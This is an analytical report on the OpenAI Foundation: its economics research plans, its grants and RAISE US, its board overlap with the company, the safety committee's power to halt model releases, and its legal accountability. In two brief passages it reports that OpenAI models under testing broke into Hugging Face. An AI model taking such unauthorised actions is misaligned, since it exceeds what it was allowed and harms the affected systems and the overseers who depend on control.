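An in-house lab could start quickly on questions that few university economists study, and could stop a failing project without waiting for a grant to end. But its staff would work for a body whose wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock, and they would help choose which outside economists get money. The job notice contains no promise that researchers may publish whatever they find. Such a promise would be easy to add, and valuable given the complaints from economists who have worked at OpenAI.

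### What could a simulated economy show?

Siddarth and Zaremba are particularly interested in multi-agent simulations, in which many separate programs, or agents, act as households and firms. Each household might start with an income, some savings and an occupation. In every round, households choose how much to spend and what work to look for, while firms choose whom to hire and which tasks to give to AI. These choices change wages and prices, which the agents respond to in the next round. A researcher could make AI cheaper over time, run the model with and without wage insurance, and compare how household incomes change.

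OpenAI is already funding a smaller version of this. A team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore is building a tool to predict how people respond to policies such as cash handouts (The Straits Times, *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI*). The team trains its system on anonymised transactions from more than a million users of a South Korean budgeting app, then uses AI agents to simulate households. Older simulations usually give households fixed rules that researchers derive from surveys and interviews.

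The team will check the predictions against what users spent around two rounds of government handouts in 2025. This is a good test only if the team keeps those months out of the training data, which covers 2023 to 2025. The team also needs an estimate of what people would have spent without the handouts. For example, someone who buys groceries with a $100 voucher and saves the $100 they would have spent on them hasn't increased their spending.

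Even a tool that passes this test could be wrong about the effects of advanced AI. People's response to a voucher is weak evidence of what they would do if their occupation disappeared. A simulation also can't establish how fast AI will improve, because the researcher has to assume a rate. And if one AI model simulates every household, its mistakes about human behaviour may repeat across all of them, so adding more agents won't average them out.

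Simulations could still help find policies that would fail to meet their own goals. For example, a tax that rises when workers' share of income falls might raise money too late, or firms might avoid it by reporting income differently. Finding such a flaw in a model is much cheaper than finding it in a real tax system. But a forecast of how many jobs AI will destroy or create would deserve much less trust.

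### Grants and studies so far

In early November, the OpenAI Foundation's news page had no headlines announcing the programme's promised first initiatives, and the programme has no well-known published study yet. As the table shows, most of the visible economic research comes from the company rather than the foundation.

| Date | Who pays | Project | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Foundation | RAISE US | Amount not public |
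| August 2026 | Company | Economic Research Exchange, first 14 researchers or teams | Research collaboration, with some access to company data |
| August 2026 | Company | Singapore household simulation | $50,000 in cash and $50,000 in credits |
| September 2026 | Foundation | Weather forecasts for small farmers | $60 million over three years |
| November 2026 | Company | AI skills for young people in the UK | £1 million |

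The farming money may do more for people's incomes than anything else on the list, but it comes from the foundation's civil society team, not from Economic Futures. OpenAI Foundation names six recipients, including the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, which will help national weather agencies adapt AI forecasts to farmers' needs. The aim is to reach 100 million farmers, at 60 cents each. The foundation has better evidence for this work than for retraining. Several randomised trials have found that farmers change what and when they plant after receiving a forecast, and that this can raise their incomes.

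### Who has the data?

Independence is especially important in this field because OpenAI sells the product that economists are studying and has the best records of how people use it. In a discussion on the company's forum, OpenAI economists presented these records as a more realistic guide to AI's effect on jobs than lists of tasks that AI could do. This is reasonable, since people may never use AI for some of those tasks. But researchers need to link the records to payroll or employment data to find out whether an employer later cut jobs.

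A company can also present the same result in very different ways. OpenAI's economists found that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. That is 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day. A firm could use the time to produce more, or to produce the same amount with about a tenth fewer staff. An AI company that wants customers and friendly regulators has a reason to emphasise the extra production.

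OpenAI's leaders also have views on the policies that this research could influence. Its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main backers of a political fund that opposes most AI safety regulation, according to Gizmodo. The day before the foundation announced the $250 million, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* (2026). He may be right, but people should be able to check this without relying on him.

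In June, OpenAI (2026) launched the Economic Research Exchange, which gives outside economists some access to its data. The first group includes Edward Miguel of Berkeley and Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago. OpenAI never shares conversations, which protects users but prevents outsiders from checking how it sorted them into categories such as writing or coding. OpenAI says in its call for proposals that it judges them partly by their relevance to its own team's priority questions. The economists have reputations to protect and may well publish unwelcome results, but the company can still influence what they study.

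The foundation could help by paying for data that doesn't come from OpenAI, such as large surveys of employers. It may do so under its plan for public statistics. It could also ask OpenAI to give outside economists more usage data, on terms that protect users' privacy.

The OpenAI Foundation already plans to negotiate with OpenAI over access to AI. Its job listing *Program Officer, AI Resources* is for someone to obtain model access and computing power for grantees from OpenAI and other suppliers. Simulations with millions of agents could need a lot of both. If the foundation bought them from OpenAI, some of its grant money would become the company's revenue, and economists studying OpenAI's effects could depend on the company for their tools and the foundation for their funding.

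### The dispute over publication

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the team's economic researchers under its new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024). Chatterji, a Duke University professor, had coordinated the Biden administration's semiconductor programme. Miles Brundage, who led the disbanded team, left at the same time. He wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications that he found it hard to publish on all the topics important to him.

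In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research with negative findings, and that at least two members of its economics team had left over this. One was Tom Cunningham, who had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT and now works at METR. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. An economist who had worked with OpenAI told WIRED anonymously that the company was increasingly publishing work that made its products look good.

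Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message soon after Cunningham left. He wrote that OpenAI should discuss "hard subjects" but also build solutions, because it is the leading company putting AI into the world and people expect it to take responsibility for the results. Landymore quotes the message at length in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Kwon has a point that a company should do more than describe the harm it causes, but it can work on solutions and still publish bad news. The quoted passage doesn't address whether OpenAI was withholding any.

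The evidence that OpenAI suppressed economic research is suggestive but limited. The later articles all rely on WIRED, so they count as one report, though WIRED had four sources for the departures. Landymore's phrase "propaganda arm" is a harsher paraphrase of what Cunningham wrote. Neither Landymore nor Gizmodo identifies a study that OpenAI refused to publish. Brundage did make a similar complaint under his own name a year earlier, but it was about publishing in general, not bad economic news.

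The way the company organises its economists is another reason for concern. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former political adviser to Bill Clinton. In a job advertisement, OpenAI describes the economics team as its hub for "understanding and communicating" AI's economic effects. An economist on that team may drop a study without being told to, simply because the person responsible for the company's public image is two levels up.

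The foundation describes itself as separate from and independent of OpenAI. It could correct much of this problem by funding economists who have no connection to the company and guaranteeing their right to publish. But if its own lab works closely with the company's team, it could make the problem worse by presenting the company's view of AI and jobs under a charity's name.

### RAISE US and cost-shifting

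Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US on 25 June 2026. It is starting with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It had already secured roughly $500 million, which Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) gives as the size of the effort. The initiative's target is $1 billion over several years, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

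Its plans overlap closely with the foundation's. In Arkansas it supports an AI tool that directs students and jobseekers to training and careers. In Maryland it will help displaced workers start businesses. It also wants to test wage insurance and short-time compensation, in which the government replaces part of workers' lost pay when an employer cuts hours instead of jobs. Its advisers include the economists David Autor and Raj Chetty and the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions.

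The four "anchor partners" are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain notes that the other three appear to be contributing through their companies, while OpenAI is contributing through its charity. It objects to the foundation paying for anything that the company "can and would have spent on itself". The objection is to cost-shifting, so it applies even if RAISE US does excellent work.

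If the company paid for a hypothetical $50 million contribution to RAISE US, all its shareholders would share the cost. The foundation would bear about $13 million through its 26% stake, and Microsoft and the other investors would bear the other $37 million. If the foundation pays instead, it bears the whole $50 million, so it has $37 million less for other work and the other investors save that amount.

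Cost-shifting happens only if the company would otherwise have paid. If the company would have refused, the foundation's grant gives RAISE US money it wouldn't have had. If the company would have given a smaller sum, the grant replaces only that sum.

There is some reason to think the company would have contributed. OpenAI would have looked bad if Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft had all paid to help workers and it had not. It also funds similar work itself. It donated £1 million to The King's Trust, a British youth charity, and expects the partnership to teach AI skills to as many as 25,000 young people. The company also gets some of the credit for RAISE US, because the launch announcement quotes Altman on the foundation's support but identifies him only as OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive.

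The case isn't conclusive, though. The foundation had made support for displaced workers one of its aims a month before the launch, so it could easily have chosen RAISE US on its merits. Anthropic has no grantmaking parent, so it could only pay through the company. But OpenAI didn't have to choose between its company and its charity, since the investment firm Blackstone and the Blackstone Charitable Foundation are both listed as supporters.

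Records from before June would be the best evidence of whether the company shifted costs to the foundation. They could show whether RAISE US first approached the company or the foundation, and whether the company had set aside money that it later withdrew. It would also help to know whether the foundation compared RAISE US with other possible grants, and whether its staff or the company's attend meetings with governors and employers. Without these records, outsiders can watch whether the company's spending on workers falls as the foundation's rises. Some cost-shifting seems more likely than not, but its scale is impossible to judge while the contribution is secret.

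Who funds this work could also affect who influences policy. RAISE US is exploring changes to corporate taxes and incentives that would encourage employers to keep people in work, according to Fortune (2026). It has promised not to use corporate contributions to fund its Policy Lab, which designs and tests such proposals. That rule excludes money from Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, but it might allow money from the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a charity even though nearly all its wealth is stock in an AI company. RAISE US could exclude that money too by treating the foundation as a corporate donor.

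## Does the foundation control the company?

The foundation has a great deal of formal control over the company. It appoints all of the company's directors, can veto changes to the company's structure and can stop the release of a model on safety grounds. It is much less clear whether the foundation uses these powers independently. Nine of its eleven directors are also directors of the company, and it has no known staff whose job is to oversee the company.

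### The rights on paper

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated the day before the recapitalization closed, lists most of the foundation's powers over the company. The foundation's Class N stock gives it the most important one, the power to appoint the company's directors. According to OpenAI, the foundation can also replace a director at any time. It keeps these powers as long as it holds the stock, and only its own board can decide to give the stock up.

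Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's board in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote. If the board consists of the nine directors it shares with the foundation, the limit is three. The shareholders can't choose the replacements, so the foundation could appoint people with the same views. Still, a director who wants to keep the job has a reason not to upset the largest investors.

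Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the appointment power could also protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit powers of this kind to defend against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Founders often hold special shares for the same reason.

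The company also needs the foundation's written approval before it does any of six things:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that states its mission
- agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue other shares that can vote in elections of directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock

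These vetoes mostly protect the foundation's own position. They don't cover the choice of a chief executive, the budget, lobbying or large contracts. The company's directors make those decisions, so the foundation can influence them only by choosing the directors.

The nonprofit had more power before October 2025 because it controlled the business at the level of management. It also had a special claim over AGI. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI. It no longer has a separate right to do that, although it could try to reach the same result through its powers over safety.

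### Power over safety

The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, whereas directors of a PBC would normally also weigh shareholders' financial interests. This is a strong rule, but its effect depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Releasing a model that could help hackers clearly counts. A Pentagon contract or a decision to give safety researchers less computing power might also count. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed its Pentagon contract.

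The mission is another source of doubt because it doesn't mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told Fortune (2026) that this omission will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. A director who sincerely believes that humanity benefits from getting a powerful model sooner could vote for a risky release while considering only the mission.

The OpenAI Charter, a set of principles that the company has to publish, includes long-term safety. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that this commitment legally binds the company, because the Charter is not part of its certificate of incorporation.

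The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board has the most direct power. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about AI safety and security.

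A contract between the foundation and the company is supposed to turn the committee's authority into a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority is public. Outsiders know that the committee can halt a release, but without these documents they can't tell whether the company needs its approval before, say, starting a large training run.

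The foundation can also use the company's staff, research and models for free. Under the Support and Services Agreement, the company has to provide whatever the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The company can't end the agreement without the foundation's written consent.

The committee could use this right to borrow engineers or examine an unreleased model, which no outside regulator or charity can normally demand. But the engineers would be checking their own employer's work, and might have to return to the managers whose decisions they had criticised. The right is therefore more useful for getting information than independent advice.

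### Nine people on both boards

The foundation's directors choose the company's directors, and most of the people they have chosen are also on the foundation's board. The table shows who they are. Not For Private Gain listed the business ties of the ten people on the board in early September 2026, before Paul Christiano joined, and found that six had commercial links to OpenAI or its market.

| Foundation director | Role on the company's board | Business ties to OpenAI or its market |
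|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chair | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Director | Chief executive of OpenAI; invests in some of its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | Founded an investment firm that is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
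| David Vélez | Director | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Director | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Non-voting observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Non-voting observer | Joined after the list; worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

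These ties vary in importance. A large bank that buys AI tools could switch to another supplier, so Vince probably has little to lose from a delayed model. D'Angelo's position is more awkward because he is on the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay models that his own company may want to offer its customers. Altman owns no OpenAI shares, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), but as chief executive he would deal with the consequences of any delay.

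OpenAI says its foundation and company share directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend only the foundation's meetings could easily miss a problem that the company's directors had been discussing for months. Two boards with different members might also block each other's decisions, which could be dangerous in an emergency.

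But the overlap weakens the foundation's main power. Suppose Kolter and Christiano wanted to remove a company director for putting growth ahead of the mission. If removal took a simple majority of the foundation's board, they would need four more votes, all from people who sit on the company's board with that director. Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board can also judge its performance more freely, because they didn't approve its decisions.

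The nine shared directors have to act for the mission at the foundation, but at the company they also have to weigh shareholders' interests in anything unrelated to safety and security. The restructuring agreements require them to take yearly training on how these duties differ. The company's chief compliance officer provides it with outside lawyers, so the directors learn about their duties to the foundation partly from a company employee. It is not publicly known whether the foundation's board has its own lawyer.

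The events of November 2023 suggest that separate directors would not be enough to give the foundation control in practice. The nonprofit's board had clear legal power to dismiss Altman and did so, but he returned within days, after most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Of the directors who dismissed him, only D'Angelo still has a seat. A future board that wanted to overrule management would face the same problem, because hundreds of researchers are much harder to replace than a chief executive.

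### New directors

In July 2026 Vélez and Vince joined both boards, increasing the number of shared directors from seven to nine. The OpenAI Foundation described them as leaders who had taken global institutions through technological change. Their experience should help a company preparing to go public, but neither is a specialist in AI safety.

Christiano's appointment in September was very different. He is an AI researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests.

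According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is a voting member of its board and sits on the Safety and Security Committee. He also remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, but will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI there. The announcement doesn't give his pay or the length of his term.

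Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI board is the best evidence that the foundation wants some independent oversight. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over the next three years, that people catastrophically and permanently lose control of AI. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he listed slower development among the measures companies can take. A board that only wanted its decisions approved would be unlikely to choose someone with these views.

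He has only one of the eleven votes on the foundation's board, though, and he can't vote at the company. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by results outsiders can verify. By that standard, his appointment shows little until outsiders can see more of the committee's work.

Only Kolter and Christiano now serve on the foundation's board alone. The memorandum had called for a "current" director to join Kolter in that position within a year, and it is up to the attorneys general whether a new director satisfies that wording. The overlap is almost the same either way, since nine of eleven members now serve on both boards and eight of ten would have if an existing director had moved instead.

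### Has the committee used its power?

Kolter gave the most useful evidence in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its many other requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is strong evidence that the committee acts, because he described specific actions in court, where a false answer could have had serious consequences. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, because a company that expects hard questions has a reason to test its models more carefully beforehand.

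The strength of the oversight is still hard to judge. Kolter's quoted answers don't include the models' names, the length of the delays or the reasons for them. The company may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has never asked for anything very expensive. The committee would be using the same power whether it delayed a release by a week for more tests or refused to release a finished model, but only a refusal would show that it can overrule the company when a lot of money is at stake.

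At the same trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." That fits badly with Kolter's testimony that the nonprofit has twice asked for a model to be delayed, which goes beyond making grants.

The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, involved models that OpenAI was still testing, so the committee's power over releases did not help prevent it. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but it is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents by 11 September, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

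Under the 2024 resolution, the committee's job covers the company's safety practices during development as well as deployment. A committee that acts only before a release can't prevent an accident with an unreleased model. To do its full job, the committee would need people to find out what happens inside the company from week to week.

### Who does the overseeing?

The known members of the Safety and Security Committee all have other work. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, D'Angelo runs Quora, and Christiano advises the government. Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, founded a security institute at Vanderbilt University. They are well qualified but are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees.

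In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help them. None of the 14 jobs that the OpenAI Foundation advertised in late November was for someone to inspect the company or advise the committee. Five were in administration and nine were in its grant programmes. The closest to an oversight role was a programme officer for AI model safety, who would work in the same programme that makes the AI resilience grants.

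OpenAI may already lend staff to the committee under the Support and Services Agreement. If so, it could easily say how many people it lends and how much of their time they spend on the committee's work. Not For Private Gain asked for such numbers because a general promise of "support" would not show whether the committee gets more help as the company grows.

The OpenAI Foundation also lacks a leader of its own. It announced in March 2026 that its board was looking for an executive director. Inside Philanthropy reported in June that the post was still empty, and the foundation had not announced an appointment by September. The post was not among the 14 jobs listed in November, but charities often search privately for their top executive.

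Until the foundation has an executive director, its programme heads report only to a board made up mostly of the company's directors. An executive director who worked only for the foundation could hire staff for the committee, commission outside advice and put the company's safety record on the board's agenda. Whether that happens will depend on how the board defines the job. Inside Philanthropy describes the role as running the philanthropy, while Not For Private Gain calls for someone who also knows enough about AI to support the foundation's oversight of safety.

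### Does wealth make the foundation less cautious?

The foundation's giving is tied to the company's success, which gives the foundation a financial reason to avoid slowing the company down. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI presents this link as a strength.

If the committee blocked an important model and the company's value fell by 5%, the foundation's stake would lose about $7 billion, based on its value at the end of 2025. That is seven times what the foundation pledged to spend in its first year. A director who cares about Alzheimer's patients might sincerely believe this loss harms the mission, since the money could have paid for research.

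The rule on safety decisions should keep the company's directors and the committee from considering the foundation's future grants, because it bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests and the foundation is a stockholder. But the rule also requires them to pursue the mission, which the grants are supposed to advance. The foundation's board could remove the doubt by stating clearly that future grants don't count in safety decisions.

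A fall in the share price would currently do little harm to the foundation's giving. The foundation is still hiring the people it needs to spend its money, and it would have more than $130 billion of equity left after a 5% fall, so no grant planned for this year would have to shrink. The conflict will get stronger if the foundation builds up large programmes that depend on a rising share price, because a fall would then force directors to cut work that people already rely on.

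The warrant adds an incentive to take risks, because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Suppose the company can choose between two plans. The first is certain to raise its share price ninefold. The second has an equal chance of raising the price eighteenfold or reducing it to zero. The foundation's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average under either plan. The warrant would pay nothing under the first plan, but would have a 50% chance of paying a great deal under the second. A foundation that cared only about money would therefore choose the second plan.

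The warrant gives more reason to worry about risky bets than about haste. Not For Private Gain objects that it rewards speed, but that is less certain. OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price when the warrant expires after 15 years, so an early rise would be worth no more than a late one. If the price didn't grow for one year, it would need to grow about 17.9% a year over the other 14 to reach the target, instead of 16.6%. One cautious year would therefore not make the target much harder to reach, unless a competitor took the company's customers in the meantime.

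The foundation's wealth could also make its oversight much stronger. The nonprofit could not have afforded a serious team of inspectors at the start of 2025, but it can now. If it employed 100 people at a generous $1 million each, including equipment and other costs, it would spend $100 million a year, which is 0.06% of its assets at the end of 2025 and a tenth of its first-year grant pledge. It could hire its own lawyers and pay outside experts to examine the company's models, so it wouldn't have to rely on borrowed employees.

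Money is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of oversight staff. A shortage of qualified people is a better one, since AI companies also want the experts the committee needs, and many can offer them shares. But the foundation has found experienced people to run its grant programmes, and it is advertising for accountants and a head of communications. Its directors seem to have put grantmaking ahead of oversight, perhaps because a foundation with $167 billion is criticised for making few grants but not for understaffing a committee.

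### The Novo Nordisk comparison

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish charity that funds science from its stake in a drug maker, owns about 28% of the company's capital, close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at closing. But the Danish foundation has about 77% of the votes, because it holds a special class of shares that carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded shares.

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
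|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's capital | About 28% | 26% at closing |
| How it controls the board | About 77% of shareholder votes | Sole power to appoint directors |
| Can it give up control? | Its own rules forbid it to sell its special shares | Its board may give up the Class N stock |
| Grants | About $1.5 billion awarded in 2024 | About $41 million in 2025; about $1 billion reportedly approved in 2026 |

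The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors is formally stronger. The Danish foundation has to win a vote at a shareholders' meeting, which it can do easily, and employees elect some of the company's directors under Danish law. But the Danish foundation's control is more permanent, because the foundation's directors can't decide to sell it.

The Danish foundation has also used its control openly. In October 2025 it wanted to change more of Novo Nordisk's board than its directors would accept. The company's chair and six other independent directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became the company's chair in November. The foundation thought the old board had responded too slowly to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs.

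The Danish foundation exercised real power, but it did so to make the business more successful, so other shareholders had a reason to accept it. OpenAI's board had no such support when it dismissed Altman in 2023. The Danish case therefore shows that a foundation can discipline a company for performing badly, but it is much weaker evidence that a foundation can hold back one that is performing well.

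Novo Nordisk's foundation also needs to do this less often, because a new medicine has to pass clinical trials and win regulators' approval before patients can buy it. AI models in the United States face no comparable approval process, so the OpenAI Foundation's committee has to do part of the job that a regulator does for medicines. The Danish foundation can concentrate on science grants and leave most decisions about drug safety to others. If the OpenAI Foundation did the same with AI, the company hoping to sell a dangerous model would be mainly responsible for deciding whether to release it.

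## Who can hold the foundation to its purpose?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the clearest legal power to make the foundation follow its purpose. The IRS can punish some abuses, and private parties can sue in a few circumstances. None of them has an obvious way to make the foundation pay its $25 billion pledge by any particular date.

### Who can sue a charity?

Shareholders who think a company's directors are wasting its money can vote against them or sue them on the company's behalf. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and scattered to organise a lawsuit. The OpenAI Foundation is an extreme case, because the Delaware Department of Justice identifies its beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits.

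A charity might spend much of its money on lawyers if any member of the public could sue it. California once left enforcement entirely to its attorney general. In 1964 the state's supreme court also let people with a special interest in a charity, such as its trustees, sue, partly because one public office can't easily police every charity. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reviewed this history in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Under the California rule, Kolter or Christiano could probably sue if they thought the other directors were misusing the foundation's assets, although a court might apply Delaware's rules instead.

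California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even those incorporated elsewhere. State attorneys general can generally demand a charity's records and ask a court to block a transaction, recover misused money or remove directors. These powers work best against self-dealing and are much harder to use against a board that is slow or chooses mediocre grants, because courts usually defer to directors' honest judgements.

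Attorneys general also have political reasons to be careful with AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway.

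The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit the foundation and, in an extreme case, revoke its tax exemption. Revocation is a poor way to protect a charity's money, because the charity would then owe more tax. The IRS can also tax insiders who receive more from a public charity than they give in return. An insider who was overpaid by $10 million would owe $2.5 million in tax and have to return the excess. Failing to return it in time would add another $20 million in tax. But the IRS can't make the foundation give faster, because the 5% payout rule doesn't apply to public charities.

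### What the restructuring agreements add

The California Attorney General's memorandum mostly gives the state information it might otherwise have to demand. Members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report demonstrating its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

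The foundation has to give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens its Class N stock in some other way
- a move of either headquarters out of California

California can hire experts to review these changes, and the foundation must pay their reasonable costs. This is useful because OpenAI could outspend a state office. But the clause covers only the listed changes, so the state would have to use its own money to investigate a risky model release or a questionable grant.

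If California's attorney general objects, the notice gives them three weeks to persuade the foundation or ask a judge to intervene, but no veto. The three weeks don't start until the notice includes all the material facts, so OpenAI can't use up that time by leaving some out.

The San Francisco Superior Court handles disputes under the memorandum. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent, but it sets no fixed penalties for a breach. Bonta agreed not to object to the deal on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that he was free to challenge the deal. A judge would probably be reluctant to undo the deal once investors had bought shares in the new company, so a narrower remedy seems more likely.

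### Is the $25 billion pledge binding?

Most of the pledge is probably not legally binding. The California memorandum contains no grant schedule, payout rate or deadline for the $25 billion. It is dated the day before OpenAI announced the pledge, and one clause excludes any other understanding between the parties on the same subject.

The Delaware statement of no objection also seems not to address grants. The state's announcement lists eight commitments, and none concerns how much the foundation must give away. Not For Private Gain matches the Delaware terms to the California ones paragraph by paragraph, and describes the few without a match as standard contract terms and a right to hire experts.

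In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose. The relevant clause requires the board to carry out the foundation's charitable purpose. A board that gave away nothing for years would presumably violate that requirement. But the agreement sets no amount for a judge to enforce, so a board that gave away $1 billion a year could argue that it was being careful with the rest.

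Ordinary contract law doesn't help much either. In the United States, a promise to give money is usually enforceable only if the recipient offered something in return or reasonably relied on the promise. The $25 billion pledge has no named recipient who could make that case. A laboratory with a signed grant agreement is in a much stronger position, especially if it has already hired people, so the pledge becomes binding only as the foundation signs each grant agreement.

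Under US accounting rules, a charity records an unconditional promise to give as an expense and a debt when it makes the promise, even if payment is years away. It doesn't record a general intention to give. The "grants payable" on the balance sheet in the foundation's tax returns will therefore be a better guide to its firm commitments than its announcements.

The foundation could easily make a stronger promise by agreeing on a payment schedule with California or giving $25 billion of shares to a separate charity with its own board. Either would reduce its flexibility, which matters when AI is changing quickly and the foundation's wealth depends on one share price. It could keep much of that flexibility by committing to a minimum amount each year and leaving the choice of grants open.

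### The September 2026 compliance review

Not For Private Gain's review is the most detailed public check of the agreements. Its five authors, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the advocacy group Encode, compared each of 20 commitments with public evidence, such as OpenAI's website, court testimony and press reports. They couldn't question directors or inspect confidential contracts.

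| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; Class N control; shared mission; published Charter; committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors' duties; charitable assets in California; foundation's vetoes; committee's approval right; committee chair's access; meetings with attorneys general; 21-day notice; training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
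| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; staff and resources for the foundation; independent majority on the company's board |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second foundation-only director; annual report |

The authors campaigned against the restructuring, so they had a reason to look for failures. Yet they didn't rate any commitment as clearly broken, and they presumed OpenAI was keeping eight of them. "Presumed" mostly means they found no sign of a breach, which is weak evidence because OpenAI would have no reason to publicise one. Outsiders can't tell from public records whether the required meetings took place or the directors attended their training.

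The three most critical ratings depend more on what the agreements were meant to achieve than on their exact words. For example, the memorandum requires the company's charter to contain the mission-only rule for safety decisions, and the charter does. The authors doubt that the company followed the rule before its models broke into Hugging Face. If they are right, the directors may have violated the charter without violating that clause of the memorandum.

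The company also only has to supply the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably requires. If the foundation never asked for people to help its Safety and Security Committee, the company may have kept its promise even though the foundation neglected its job. The memorandum lets the company's board decide whether directors' outside interests compromise their independence. The authors acknowledge that Altman is the only director who is an employee or manager, but they think too many of the others have business ties to OpenAI.

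The review is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a verdict. The attorneys general can already answer some of those questions. For instance, OpenAI had to give California a copy of the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so officials there should know how far that right extends, even though the public doesn't.

### The deadlines after one year

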